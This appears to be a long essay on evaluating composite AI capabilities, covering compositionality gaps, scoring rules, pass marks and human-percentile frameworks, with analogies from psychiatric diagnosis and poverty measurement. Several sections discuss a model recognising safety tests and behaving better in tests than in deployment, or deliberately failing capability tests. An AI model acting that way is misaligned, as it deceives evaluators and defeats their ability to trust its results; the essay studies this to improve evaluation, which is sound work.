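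The cleanest comparison is in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which trained models in new skills for handling digits and editing records. When a model had to apply two of these skills in a single request, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%. When it applied them to the same inputs in two separate requests, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%, so missing skills can't explain the difference. But the models could usually combine a new digit skill with an operation they had met in training, so the failure may be due more to a lack of practice than to a general inability to combine skills.

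These 2026 results don't show how the most capable systems would perform. The figures for o4-mini suggest that systems that reason at length would have a much smaller gap on such questions.

### When choosing is the missing component

Sometimes a model seems unable to combine skills when it actually lacks one that nobody tested. Liu and colleagues played audio models recordings of two spoken questions and asked them to answer only one, such as the one from the female speaker. They tested separately whether a model could identify each speaker's gender, pick the segment that matched a description, and answer both questions. Accuracy on the combined task was lower than on the questions alone in 39 of 40 settings, by an average of 26.7 percentage points.

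If choosing the wrong question were the only problem, combined accuracy should roughly equal the accuracy of choosing multiplied by the accuracy of answering. The next table compares the two figures, in per cent, for maths questions with gender as the cue.

| | Answers the questions | Chooses the right one | Product | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o | 88.7 | 94.8 | 84.1 | 93.3 |
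| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.4 | 76.7 | 63.2 | 47.7 |

MiniCPM-o showed no failure to combine the two skills. It did better on the combined task than on the questions alone, perhaps because it had to give only one answer instead of two. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 15 points below the product of its separate scores for choosing and answering, and 19 to 23 points below it with the other cues, so it had some difficulty beyond those two skills. The product is the expected score only if errors in choosing and answering are unrelated, which may not be quite true.

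Qwen2.5-Omni identified the speakers' gender 95% of the time but chose the right segment only 77% of the time. It often detected a man and a woman but did not reliably match each voice to its position, much like the assistant that retrieves two children and two dental appointments but not which appointment belongs to which child. An evaluator who tested only recognition and maths would have missed this matching component.

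### Is a system only as good as its weakest ability?

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested broader abilities in *Law of the Weakest Link*. Their benchmark has 1,400 prompts, with 100 for each of seven abilities, such as reasoning, coding and Spanish, and 100 for each of seven pairs of abilities, such as coding with reasoning. GPT-4o graded the answers of 17 models, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 100.

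In 58 cases, a model's scores on two abilities differed by more than three points. In 38 of these cases, its score on the pair was lower than both individual scores. In the other 20, it was between them but closer to the lower one. Scores averaged 65.7 on single abilities and 58.7 on pairs.

Most of the paired prompts were new, however, so they may have been harder. Two sets allow a fairer comparison because the researchers made them by translating existing English prompts into Spanish. In the published scores, the 17 models scored an average of only 1.6 points lower on the translated reasoning prompts, and the 12 models that accept images scored an average of 0.6 points lower on the translated image prompts. Spanish may be unusually easy to combine with other abilities, but these drops are so much smaller than the overall seven-point gap that differences in difficulty could account for much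 of that gap.

A follow-up experiment better supports the idea of a weakest link. Zhong and colleagues wrote standing instructions for two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to improve one ability at a time. Haiku was weaker at image recognition than at reasoning.

| Instructions for Haiku aimed at | Image recognition | Reasoning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | +3.7 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
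| Reasoning | −1.0 | +2.9 | −3.5 |

In ten cases across the two models, one ability rose while the other fell, and in nine of those the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. The pattern is striking, but it comes from only two models, both now old. It also concerns performance on tasks that need both abilities, so it doesn't settle whether a composite score should equal the lowest component score.

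### Combining findings instead of abilities

Evaluators can make a similar mistake in their own reasoning when they assume that two well-supported findings together support a third. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues against this assumption in roughly the following steps.

1. A benchmark score bears on a decision only through several inferences, for example from the score to performance on other tasks, and from that performance to results in use.
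2. The evidence for each inference covers a particular system, set of cases, set of conditions, outcome and period.
3. Two inferences form a chain only if the first ends where the second begins on all five points, or if separate evidence covers the difference.
4. Even if they meet, the support may not carry over. The second relation may differ between systems that did well and badly in the first study, or both studies may share the same source of error.
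5. So good evidence for each inference separately isn't enough to support the conclusion of the chain.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model that behaved well in safety tests will behave well after release. One study finds that the model does badly on test items that ask it to judge whether it is being tested or deployed. Another finds that models behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use when they don't recognise the test. She concludes that she can trust the safety results.

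The problem is in the third step. The stage-judgement items are direct questions about whether a short text comes from an evaluation, but the developer's safety tests may be long tasks with simulated customers and files, and no such question. A model could do badly on the items and still notice that the customers are fake. Because the cases, conditions and outcome all differ, the developer needs to measure whether the model recognises her safety tests in particular.

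Suppose she does this with 100 safety tests and two models. The high scorer on stage judgement recognises 80 of the tests and the low scorer recognises 20. In 40 of these 100 cases of recognition, the model later behaves worse on a matching task in ordinary use. Neither model behaves worse when it hasn't recognised the test. Multiplying each model's recognition rate by 40% predicts that the high scorer will behave worse on 32% of the matching tasks (0.8 × 40%) and the low scorer on 8% (0.2 × 40%). But if all 40 cases came from the high scorer, the true rates are 40% and 0%. The prediction is wrong even though the two studies match on all five points, because the effect of recognising a test depends on the model.

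In the third step, Reynolds asks evaluators to list only the differences between studies that could plausibly change the result, and allows them to show that a difference is harmless. Without these allowances, the step would rule out almost every chain, because no two studies match completely. Someone still has to judge which differences could plausibly matter, since the argument doesn't settle that. Reynolds also accepts that existing theories of test validity have room for the principle, and presents the paper as a way to apply it systematically.

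The argument shows that a conclusion lacks support, but the conclusion may still be true. Often the developer can get support with less effort by testing the conclusion directly. She could compare the model's behaviour on the same requests in tests and in a closely monitored trial with real users. For composite capabilities, she could similarly include tasks that require the components together.

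### A test set that separates the failures

Suppose a model's instructions name a different folder for reports written in training, in an internal test, in an outside test and in ordinary use. An evaluator writes 100 scenarios, 25 for each situation, and uses each scenario in four ways:

- The *stage item* asks which of the four situations this is.
- The *rule item* names the situation and asks which folder to use.
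- The *integrated task* asks the model to save the report in the right folder, without mentioning the situation.
- The *two-request version* first asks which situation this is, then shows the model its own answer and asks it to save the report.

Each use of a scenario needs a new session, because a question about the situation might prompt the model to think about that situation later. The exception is the last version, where the two requests share a session. The next table gives hypothetical results for three models, as the number of scenarios out of 100.

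| Model | Stage item right | Rule item right | Both right | Saves correctly, one request | Saves correctly, two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 55 | 100 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Q | 95 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 92 |
| R | 95 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 41 |

P lacks one of the components. It often can't tell which situation it is in, and this explains all its mistakes in saving. Q has both components but fails to combine them in a single request. R also has both, but splitting the task doesn't help, so the integrated task probably needs something the evaluator didn't list, such as the ability to use the file system. The evaluator could check by naming the folder and asking R to save a report there.

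A longer task may need more intermediate versions. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) give models the solutions to the early steps of a problem, one at a time. In their example, a model has to add up the eggs a woman uses, subtract them from the total, and multiply the remainder by the price. It fails on its own and when told how many eggs she uses, but succeeds when also told how many remain. The researchers conclude that it can't combine subtraction with multiplication. But it might just be unable to subtract, so the evaluator also needs a separate subtraction item.

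Lucky guesses can make a model appear to fail at combining abilities. Suppose P recognises 40 of the 100 situations, guesses among the four options in the other 60, and gets 15 of those right. When it saves the reports it guesses again, and is right again in only about 4 of those 15. It therefore saves about 44 reports correctly out of the 55 scenarios in which it had both items right. By the usual definition this is a compositionality gap of 20%, although P never fails to combine what it knows. The evaluator can reduce this error by asking each stage item several times in different words and counting only consistent answers.

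These comparisons require results for every scenario, because averages can stay the same while individual answers change. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks. In the typical pairing, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven.

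## Requiring all components, any one, or some number of them

Good test items give an evaluator a pass or a fail on each component, but regulators and customers often want a single answer about whether a model has situational awareness or an assistant has long-term memory. Doctors who diagnose depression and economists who count the poor have the same problem, and both have adopted rules that fall between requiring every component and requiring only one.

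### Four rules and the concepts they fit

Suppose a construct has n components and a system passes c of them. An evaluator can turn c into a yes or no in four common ways:

- The *all-components rule* gives a yes if c = n.
- The *any-component rule* gives a yes if c is at least 1.
- The *at-least-k rule* gives a yes if c is at least k, a number the evaluator chooses. It becomes the any-component rule when k = 1 and the all-components rule when k = n.
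- The *core-plus rule* gives a yes if the system passes a required core and also at least k of the other components.

The all-components rule fits concepts defined by *necessary conditions*, all of which a thing must meet to fall under the concept. A bachelor has to be an adult, male and unmarried, and a married man can't make up for being married by meeting the other two conditions. The any-component rule fits concepts with several *sufficient conditions*, each of which is enough on its own. In many countries, for example, people can be citizens through their birthplace, their parents or naturalisation.

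Some concepts seem to have neither kind of condition. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win or lose. Games also differ in whether they take skill, like football, or luck, like roulette. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he compared to the resemblances within a family, where some members share a nose and others a way of walking. Philosophers call such a concept a *cluster concept* if it applies to anything that has enough of the features on a list, none of which is necessary.

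The at-least-k rule is the obvious way to score a cluster concept, but it is only approximate. It needs a complete list of features and a threshold, neither of which Wittgenstein gave, and it treats all features as interchangeable. The core-plus rule suits a concept with both required and optional components, such as eligibility for a job that requires a driving licence and any two of four other qualifications.

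A construct with five components has 32 possible patterns of passes and fails. The rules differ greatly in how many of them they accept.

| Rule | Kind of concept | Patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five | necessary conditions that are jointly enough | 1 |
| One named component and at least two of the other four | a necessary core with a cluster around it | 11 |
| At least three | a cluster | 16 |
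| Any one | alternative sufficient conditions | 31 |

A reader learns more from a positive result when fewer combinations of component results can produce it. If the rule requires all components, she knows that the system passed every one, but if it requires any one, she knows only that the system passed at least one.

Two systems that pass a rule requiring at least k of n components must share at least 2k − n of them, if that number is positive. If the rule requires three of five, the systems share at least one component, but if it requires two of five, both can pass without sharing any.

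### Five symptoms out of nine

Psychiatrists diagnose major depression with a core-plus rule from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A patient must have had at least five of nine symptoms almost every day for two weeks, and at least one of them must be depressed mood or loss of interest. *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* lists the other seven symptoms as a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowed movement, fatigue, worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.

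This rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* gives the general formula for the number of ways to have at least K symptoms out of N, which is the sum of N! / (k!(N − k)!) for every k from K to N. For depression, the calculation has three steps:

1. Ignore the core for the moment. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine, which makes 256.
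2. Count the combinations that contain neither core symptom. All their symptoms come from the other seven, so there are 21 ways to have five, 7 to have six and 1 to have seven, which makes 29.
3. Subtract these from the total: 256 − 29 = 227.

The core therefore removes only 11% of the combinations. Most of the remaining 227 also occur in practice. Mark Zimmerman and colleagues found 170 of them in a study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients, cited in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*.

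Two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. The formula above gives a minimum of 2 × 5 − 9 = 1, and *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* confirms this. Even the shared symptom can take opposite forms. One woman might have depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, fatigue and feelings of guilt. Another might have loss of interest, slowed movement, poor concentration and thoughts of death, and sleep twelve hours a night. They share only disturbed sleep, and one sleeps too little while the other sleeps too much. If researchers count such variants separately, the number of profiles rises from 227 to about 16,400.

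Other diagnoses have looser rules. Generalised anxiety disorder requires three of six listed symptoms, so two patients can share none of the six. Catatonia requires three of twelve, so four patients can have entirely different symptoms.

Such a diagnosis can still be useful if one underlying condition produces the various symptoms, because a treatment for that condition might help all the patients. *The Phenomenology of Major Depression and the Representativeness and Nature of DSM Criteria* therefore warns psychiatrists not to treat the criteria as all there is to know about the disorder. Thase, Yonkers and Rapaport describe the five-symptom threshold as not empirically developed, and they worry that doctors will ignore patients who suffer badly but have too few of the listed symptoms.

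Suppose an evaluator applied this rule to memory by listing nine abilities and requiring five. One assistant might pass without being able to update an old address, and another without being able to recall any event. The rule would have the same weakness here but not the same justification, because no single hidden condition need explain both results. The two assistants may store information in completely different ways.

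### Between union and intersection

Economists who measure poverty have studied the choice of k more carefully. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) describes a method with two cutoffs. The first, which corresponds to a pass mark, determines whether a person is deprived in a given dimension, such as schooling. The second is k, the number of dimensions in which someone must be deprived to count as poor. Economists call the rule with k = 1 the *union* approach and the rule that requires deprivation in every dimension the *intersection* approach.

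Alkire and Foster applied the method to three dimensions of deprivation in a survey of 19,752 Indonesian adults. They counted a person as deprived in expenditure if her household spent less than 150,000 rupiah, in health if her body mass index was below 18.5, and in schooling if she had attended school for less than six years.

| A person is poor if she is deprived in | Share of adults who are poor |
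|---|---|
| at least one dimension (union) | 57.7% |
| at least two | 22.5% |
| expenditure and at least one other | 18.0% |
| all three (intersection) | 3.9% |

The union approach identifies nearly fifteen times as many poor people as the intersection approach, using the same survey and the same cutoffs within each dimension. The third row is a core-plus rule. Alkire and Foster gave expenditure a weight of 1.5 and the other dimensions 0.75 each, then required a total of 2.25, which only people deprived in expenditure can reach. The 4.5% of adults who count as poor in the second row but not the third were underweight and had little schooling, but their households spent enough.

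According to Alkire and Foster, the union approach would be right if a person needed enough in every dimension to avoid poverty. But a single deprivation may have a cause other than poverty, as when a wealthy woman is thin because she runs marathons. With many dimensions, the approach would also count most of the population as poor. The intersection approach would be right if having enough in one dimension always prevented poverty, but it would exclude a healthy man who is deprived in every other dimension.

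They suggest several ways to choose a number between these extremes. The choice can be based on a moral judgement, evidence about what people value, or a budget. If each deprivation were a terrible abuse of human rights, for example, one would be enough. A government with money for a tenth of the population could pick the number that identifies about a tenth.

Choosing k, the number of components required, so that a set share passes makes sense for distributing aid but not for describing an AI system. If an evaluator chose k so that a tenth of models passed, a model could stop counting as having long-term memory because a competitor released a better model, even though the first model had not changed.

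Permanyer and Riffe, in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, object that a simple count ignores how deprivations interact. Illness and lack of health insurance, for instance, may be far worse together than illness and lack of schooling. Weights help in some cases, as the Indonesian example shows, but they can't express every sensible rule. Suppose an evaluator wants to accept systems with both A and B, or both C and D, but reject those with only A and C or only B and D. No weights will do this, because the two accepted pairs together contain the same four components as the two rejected pairs, and so have the same total weight. The accepted pairs therefore can't both reach a threshold that the rejected pairs both miss. She would have to write the rule out in words, which is usually clearer.

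Alkire and Foster recommend checking whether values near the chosen k would change the conclusion. In their American data, which cover 45,884 adults and four dimensions, the share of people counted as poor depended on k, but for every k from 1 to 4 it was highest among Hispanic adults, lower among African Americans and lowest among white adults. Evaluators of AI systems can run the same check in minutes, and they should report it if a model passes with k = 3 but not with k = 4.

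### Four tests for one system

The forecasting site Metaculus has a well-known all-components rule for AI. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), a user called Anthony asked forecasters for a date. An older wording of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, requires one system to meet four criteria:

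- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, which mostly ask what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
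- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", which means, for example, that it can explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. This excludes a bundle of four specialised programs. It also rules out the common shortcut of adding together results from different models. For example, gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only an old Atari game.

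The question was still open in every 2026 listing found. The forecasters' median date was 17 October 2027 in autumn 2025. Metaculus showed 23 June 2028 in June 2026 and 3 September 2027 in a later listing, with half of the forecast probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

An open question is weak evidence that no system could pass, because someone has to demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, or its developer has to state credibly that it does. If nobody tests a strong model on Montezuma's Revenge, the question can stay open whatever the model can do. A model that was excellent at maths would also fail if it had read eleven SAT exams, which is over the limit.

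The four tasks are signs of general intelligence rather than parts of it. Many intelligent people have never played Montezuma's Revenge, and by definition about three quarters of SAT candidates score below the 75th percentile. Requiring all four tasks makes sense mainly because narrow programs can do each one separately. Even so, a developer might train one model specifically for these four tasks without making it much better at anything else.

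The question's author at least fixed a rule in advance. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that artificial general intelligence had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

### Parts, routes or signs?

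To choose a rule, an evaluator should first ask whether the components are parts of the construct, alternative ways of having it, or only signs that it is present.

Requiring every component is right when the construct can't exist if one is missing. For example, a memory of what happened, where and when needs all three elements and the connections between them. Other parts, like the bell on a bicycle, can be included in a description of the construct but shouldn't be required for something to count as an instance of it. If the question is whether a pilot has any awareness at all, Endsley's projection, the ability to foresee what the traffic will do, is closer to an optional part than a necessary one.

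The any-component rule suits capabilities that a system can have in more than one way. For example, Clive Wearing, the musician with amnesia, still has long-term memory because he kept his knowledge of facts. Each component must be sufficient by itself, however. Saying "I don't know" is excluded because a system with no memory can do that.

For signs, the at-least-k rule or a graded score is usually best, because several signs together are better evidence than one. A single sign can appear without the construct or be missing when the construct is present. An evaluator can recognise a sign by asking whether someone could change it directly without changing the construct. Aspirin lowers a fever without curing the infection, so fever is a sign of infection. Similarly, a developer could train a model to answer a benchmark's questions about tests and deployment without making it any better at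 noticing when it is being tested during its work.

The obvious difficulty is that experts disagree about whether items are signs of the thing being measured or parts of it. Decades of research have not settled this for the nine symptoms used to diagnose depression. Many psychiatrists regard them as signs of an underlying disorder, but some psychologists think the disorder just is a set of symptoms that sustain one another. For example, a man who sleeps badly is tired, so he can't concentrate, so he feels worthless and sleeps worse.

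This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive the rule from theory alone. It is less serious for an evaluator with a particular decision to make, since she can apply the rule each view implies and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, she doesn't need to settle the dispute. If it changes, she should publish both verdicts, because choosing one would make her report look more certain than the theory behind it.

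### What will the verdict be used to claim?

Claims that sound alike may need different rules. "This assistant has some long-term memory" is true if it remembers anything from one session to the next. "This assistant can manage a family's medical appointments" is true only if it remembers everything the job requires, including who has an appointment, what the family said about it and whether the time has changed. If an assistant recalls old facts perfectly but never updates them, the first claim is true and the second is false.

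One might object that this makes the construct depend on who is asking. The same assistant could have long-term memory for one customer and lack it for another, when a measurement should be the same for everyone. Worse, a company could look at its results and then pick the claim that its product satisfies.

But the assistant has the same abilities in both cases, and the claims differ only in which abilities they cover. The apparent contradiction comes from using "has long-term memory" as shorthand for both claims. Evaluators can avoid it by stating the claim in the verdict, as in "passes all three components needed for managing appointments". The worry about companies is justified, and the best protection is for evaluators to publish the claim and the rule before running the tests.

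### Which mistake costs more?

An evaluator can wrongly conclude that a system has a composite capability, or wrongly conclude that it lacks one. With the same tests and pass marks, requiring all components makes the first mistake less likely, and requiring any one component makes the second less likely. A hospital has much more reason to want a strict rule than a company choosing an assistant to plan office lunches. A patient may die if the hospital trusts an assistant that forgets allergies, whereas if the company rejects a good assistant, an employee just has to keep a list instead.

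Psychiatrists sometimes adjust k for this kind of reason. DSM-5 has a label, "mixed features", for depressed patients who also have symptoms of mania. Studies generally found that few patients qualified, so *How Many Criteria Should Be Required* (Zimmerman and Mackin, 2026) examined what would happen if doctors required two manic symptoms instead of three. Lowering the number can reduce missed cases, but it risks applying the label to people it doesn't fit.

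This reasoning is flawed because consequences don't determine what is true. Whether an assistant remembers a conversation can't depend on how upset someone would be if it didn't. An evaluator who changed the definition of memory whenever the stakes rose would also make her results impossible to compare.

I think the objection is right about definitions, so evaluators should consider the consequences of error last. The claim and the components' relation to the construct should determine what has to be true. Evaluators can then use the consequences of error to decide how much evidence to require before acting as if it were true. Often they can do this by adding test items or moving a pass mark, without changing the rule. Changing k to suit the consequences is most defensible when the components are signs of the construct and k was partly arbitrary to begin with, as in the psychiatric case.

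### Showing that an ability is absent

Safety evaluations often aim to show that a system can't do something, which reverses the rule for combining components. If a harm requires abilities A, B and C together, an evaluator must find all three to show that the system has what the harm requires, but she can rule the harm out by showing that one is absent. If any one of the abilities is enough to cause the harm, finding one is cause for alarm, and she must show that all three are absent to rule the harm out.

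More generally, if a harm needs at least k of n abilities, the evaluator has to show that n − k + 1 of them are absent, because the system then has at most k − 1.

| The harm needs | For alarm, show | For reassurance, show |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | all three present | any one absent |
| at least two of the three | any two present | any two absent |
| any one of the three | one present | all three absent |

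In the poverty figures, likewise, the union approach counts an Indonesian adult as poor if they have at least one deprivation, so the 42.3% who are not poor have enough in all three dimensions. Applying an any-component rule to being poor therefore means applying an all-components rule to not being poor. An evaluator who borrows a rule from another field has to check whether the rule counts abilities or the lack of them.

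The last row of the table applies to a hospital that wants assurance that an assistant keeps nothing about patients between sessions. A stored fact or a stored conversation can reveal a diagnosis, so the hospital must rule out every kind of memory. A low average score on a memory benchmark would not be enough, because the assistant could still have one kind.

The harm from situational awareness that most worries safety researchers is that a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. On a simple account, the model has to know that it is a model whose developers test it, recognise that the present task is a test, and use this knowledge to decide how to behave. If it needs all three, showing that it lacks one is enough to rule out this harm.

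But the model might recognise a test in several ways. It might notice an unusual layout, see that the customers are implausible, or read a file that mentions the evaluation. If A is self-knowledge, C is use of the knowledge, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ are the ways to recognise a test, the harm requires:

- A and (B₁ or B₂ or B₃) and C

An evaluator can rule out the capability by showing that A is absent, that C is absent, or that all three Bs are absent. Showing that the model ignores the layout isn't enough, because the model may still notice the customers.

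The argument works only if each ability is necessary. Suppose training has made a model more careful whenever it sees lettered answer options. It could then behave better in tests than in ordinary use without knowing it is a model, so a lack of self-knowledge would not rule out the harm. The list of ways to recognise a test must also be complete, and an evaluator can rarely be sure that it is.

When a benchmark requires all components, adding more makes false reassurance more likely. For example, if a benchmark for situational awareness also requires a model to recognise its own writing, a model that fails this item is scored as "not situationally aware" even if it recognises every safety test. A benchmark used to support a safety claim should therefore require only the abilities a model would need to cause the harm in question.

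It is also harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A few clear successes that luck can't explain show that a model has the ability, but a failure may come from a confusing prompt, a missing tool or too few attempts. A model that recognises tests could even deliberately fail a test of that ability. Evaluators therefore need to be able to score each component as shown present, shown absent or undetermined.

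### Rules for situational awareness and long-term memory

The following rules seem best for four claims that people might want to make.

| Claim | What the evaluator has to show | An undetermined component counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The model has full situational awareness in the AI safety sense | self-knowledge, recognition of the current stage and use of that knowledge are all present | absent |
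| The model can't behave well just for these safety tests | at least one ability that this requires is absent, with every known route to it ruled out | present |
| The assistant has some long-term memory | at least one kind of memory for things learned in use is present | absent |
| The assistant can manage a family's medical appointments | memory for facts, memory for events and updating are all present | absent |

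For full situational awareness, requiring any one component would be almost useless, because a model could pass just by knowing that it is a language model. Requiring two of the three isn't much better, because a model that knows what it is and uses that knowledge would get the same result as one that recognises tests and uses that, although the second is much more worrying. If all three are required, a model that recognises every test but never acts on it will fail, which is acceptable if the verdict includes the word "full" and the evaluator publishes the three results beside it.

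Evaluators may be unable to establish either of the first two claims in the table for a given model. Suppose they find that a model has self-knowledge and recognises 80 of 100 safety tests, but they can't determine whether it uses this knowledge. They haven't shown that the model has full situational awareness or that its safety results are trustworthy. A headline that the model "lacks situational awareness" would be wrong, and it would reassure people who should keep investigating.

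The any-component rule is right for the claim that an assistant has some long-term memory, because having any one kind of long-term memory is enough to make the claim true. An adaptive spam filter would pass under this rule, even though the evaluator counts only things learned in use. A buyer who wants more memory than a spam filter has needs a more demanding claim. Memory for events needs a stricter rule, because episodic memory is defined by properties that must all be present.

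The list of components for the appointments claim could have been longer. For example, it could have included learning how the family likes its reminders worded, which is pleasant but not necessary. If such extras count towards the verdict, they should go in the "plus" part of a core-plus rule, where no number of them can make up for a core failure such as sending a child to the dentist on the wrong day.

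None of the four claims uses the at-least-k rule for its components, because the components aren't interchangeable. The rule is more useful for deciding whether a single component is present. An evaluator might test stage recognition with eight kinds of scenario, such as coding tasks, customer complaints and medical questions, and require success on at least six. Which six matters less, because they are all signs of one ability, and any two models that pass will have at least four successful kinds in common.

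## Setting pass marks and counting the errors each rule makes

The rules in the previous section all need a pass or fail on each component. Most tests produce a score, so an evaluator has to choose a pass mark, and some systems will wrongly pass or fail by chance. These errors affect some rules more than others.

### Where to put the mark

Exam boards often ask experts to set the pass mark by judging the items. In a common version, named after William Angoff, each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates her chance of getting each item right. If the estimates for four items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the candidate would average 2.8 correct answers out of four, so the pass mark is 70%.

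The method works for nurses because examiners have met many barely competent nurses. Nobody has the same experience with AI systems that have barely enough memory, and items that are hard for people, such as repeating twenty digits, may be easy for machines. Experts are probably more reliable at judging which mistakes are serious, for example whether an assistant that misses a changed appointment should ever pass.

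An evaluator can instead set the mark at a human percentile, such as the score that half of people reach. The result depends on which people take the test. *The Limits of Multiple Measures to Increase Equity in Gifted Programs* (Long, Peters and colleagues, 2024) compared selecting the top 5% of pupils in each school with selecting the top 5% in each district. With the same answers, a pupil in a weak school can be in the top 5% of the school but not of the district. A human percentile can also be a low mark. People answering from memory got 23.2% right on EMemBench's text games, so a system could beat the average person there and still get three out of four questions wrong.

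An evaluator can also base the pass mark on the job the system will do. If a family has 100 appointments a year and will accept two mistakes, the assistant has to handle 98% of them correctly. If each appointment requires it to remember both who is going and whether the time has changed, and errors in the two are unrelated, it needs about 99% on each, because 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. This assumes that the test items are as hard as the real appointments, which an evaluator can only check by trying some systems on the job. Burnell and colleagues also say that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system in the work it will do.

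For a claim about a job, the pass mark should reflect how many mistakes are tolerable in that job, if anyone can say. A percentile suits a claim that compares a system with people. I would use expert judgement mainly where neither kind of evidence exists.

A short test will often misclassify systems near the pass mark, wherever the mark is set. The next table shows the chance of scoring at least 80% for two systems, one that gets 85% of all possible items right and one that gets 75% right.

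| System's true rate | Passes with 20 items | Passes with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 93% |
| 75% | 41% | 15% |

With 20 items, the weaker system passes 40% of the time. Adding items is usually the easiest way to reduce both kinds of error, as long as the new items test the same component.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that uses human percentiles for general intelligence as a whole. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

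The protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be *held out*, meaning that developers can't see them and train on them. They should also vary in difficulty and format, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school degree.
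3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues restrict the sample to people with this much schooling because real work relies on knowledge and abilities that people usually develop through formal education. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, which is presumably higher. A system could therefore reach "human level" in one framework but not the other.

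The protocol is a proposal, and the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. The paper describes existing benchmarks as inadequate, partly because many are public and partly because some faculties have few good tests. To fill the gaps, Google held a contest on Kaggle, its site for data-science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, according to Burnell and colleagues. An entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), explains the contest's premise that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a high score may only show that a model has seen similar problems before.

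Google planned to announce the results on 1 June, but searches turned up no list of winners. The contest left out five of the ten faculties, including memory, so even a full set of winning tests couldn't produce a ten-faculty profile.

### How many people are above the median at everything?

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles: a system below the human median on at least one of ten faculties, one above the median on all ten, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten. They say the first has significant cognitive weaknesses, while the second can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample.

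Being above the median on all ten faculties is an all-components rule, and very few people would pass it. Half of people are above the median on any one faculty, so if the ten were unrelated, 1 in 1,024 people (½¹⁰, or about 0.1%) would be above the median on all of them.

Human abilities aren't unrelated, however. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and two of the ten faculties are combinations of the rest. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The share is then exactly 1 in 11:

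1. Write a person's score on faculty i as G + Sᵢ. G is the same for all ten faculties and Sᵢ is specific to one. All eleven quantities are independent draws from one normal distribution with a mean of zero. Any two scores have half their variance in common, which gives the correlation of 0.5.
2. The median score is zero, so she is above the median on faculty i if G + Sᵢ > 0, or in other words if G > −Sᵢ.
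3. She is above the median on all ten if G is larger than every one of the ten numbers −S₁ to −S₁₀.
4. A normal distribution with a mean of zero is symmetrical, so −Sᵢ has the same distribution as Sᵢ. G and the ten numbers are therefore eleven independent draws from the same distribution.
5. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that it is G is 1/11, or 9.1%.

The same argument gives 1/(n + 1) for n faculties.

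| Number of faculties | Above the median on all, if unrelated | Above the median on all, if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative, not an estimate for these ten faculties. On either assumption, at least ten people in eleven are below the median on at least one of them. If a below-median score counts as a significant cognitive weakness in an AI system, then nearly everyone has such a weakness by the same standard.

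The claim about matching half of the sample can also mislead. A system exactly at the median on every faculty beats half of the people on memory and half on reasoning, but they are different halves. By symmetry, only 1 person in 11 is below it on all ten faculties, and another 1 in 11 is above it on all ten. The other 9 in 11 are better than the system on some faculties and worse on others.

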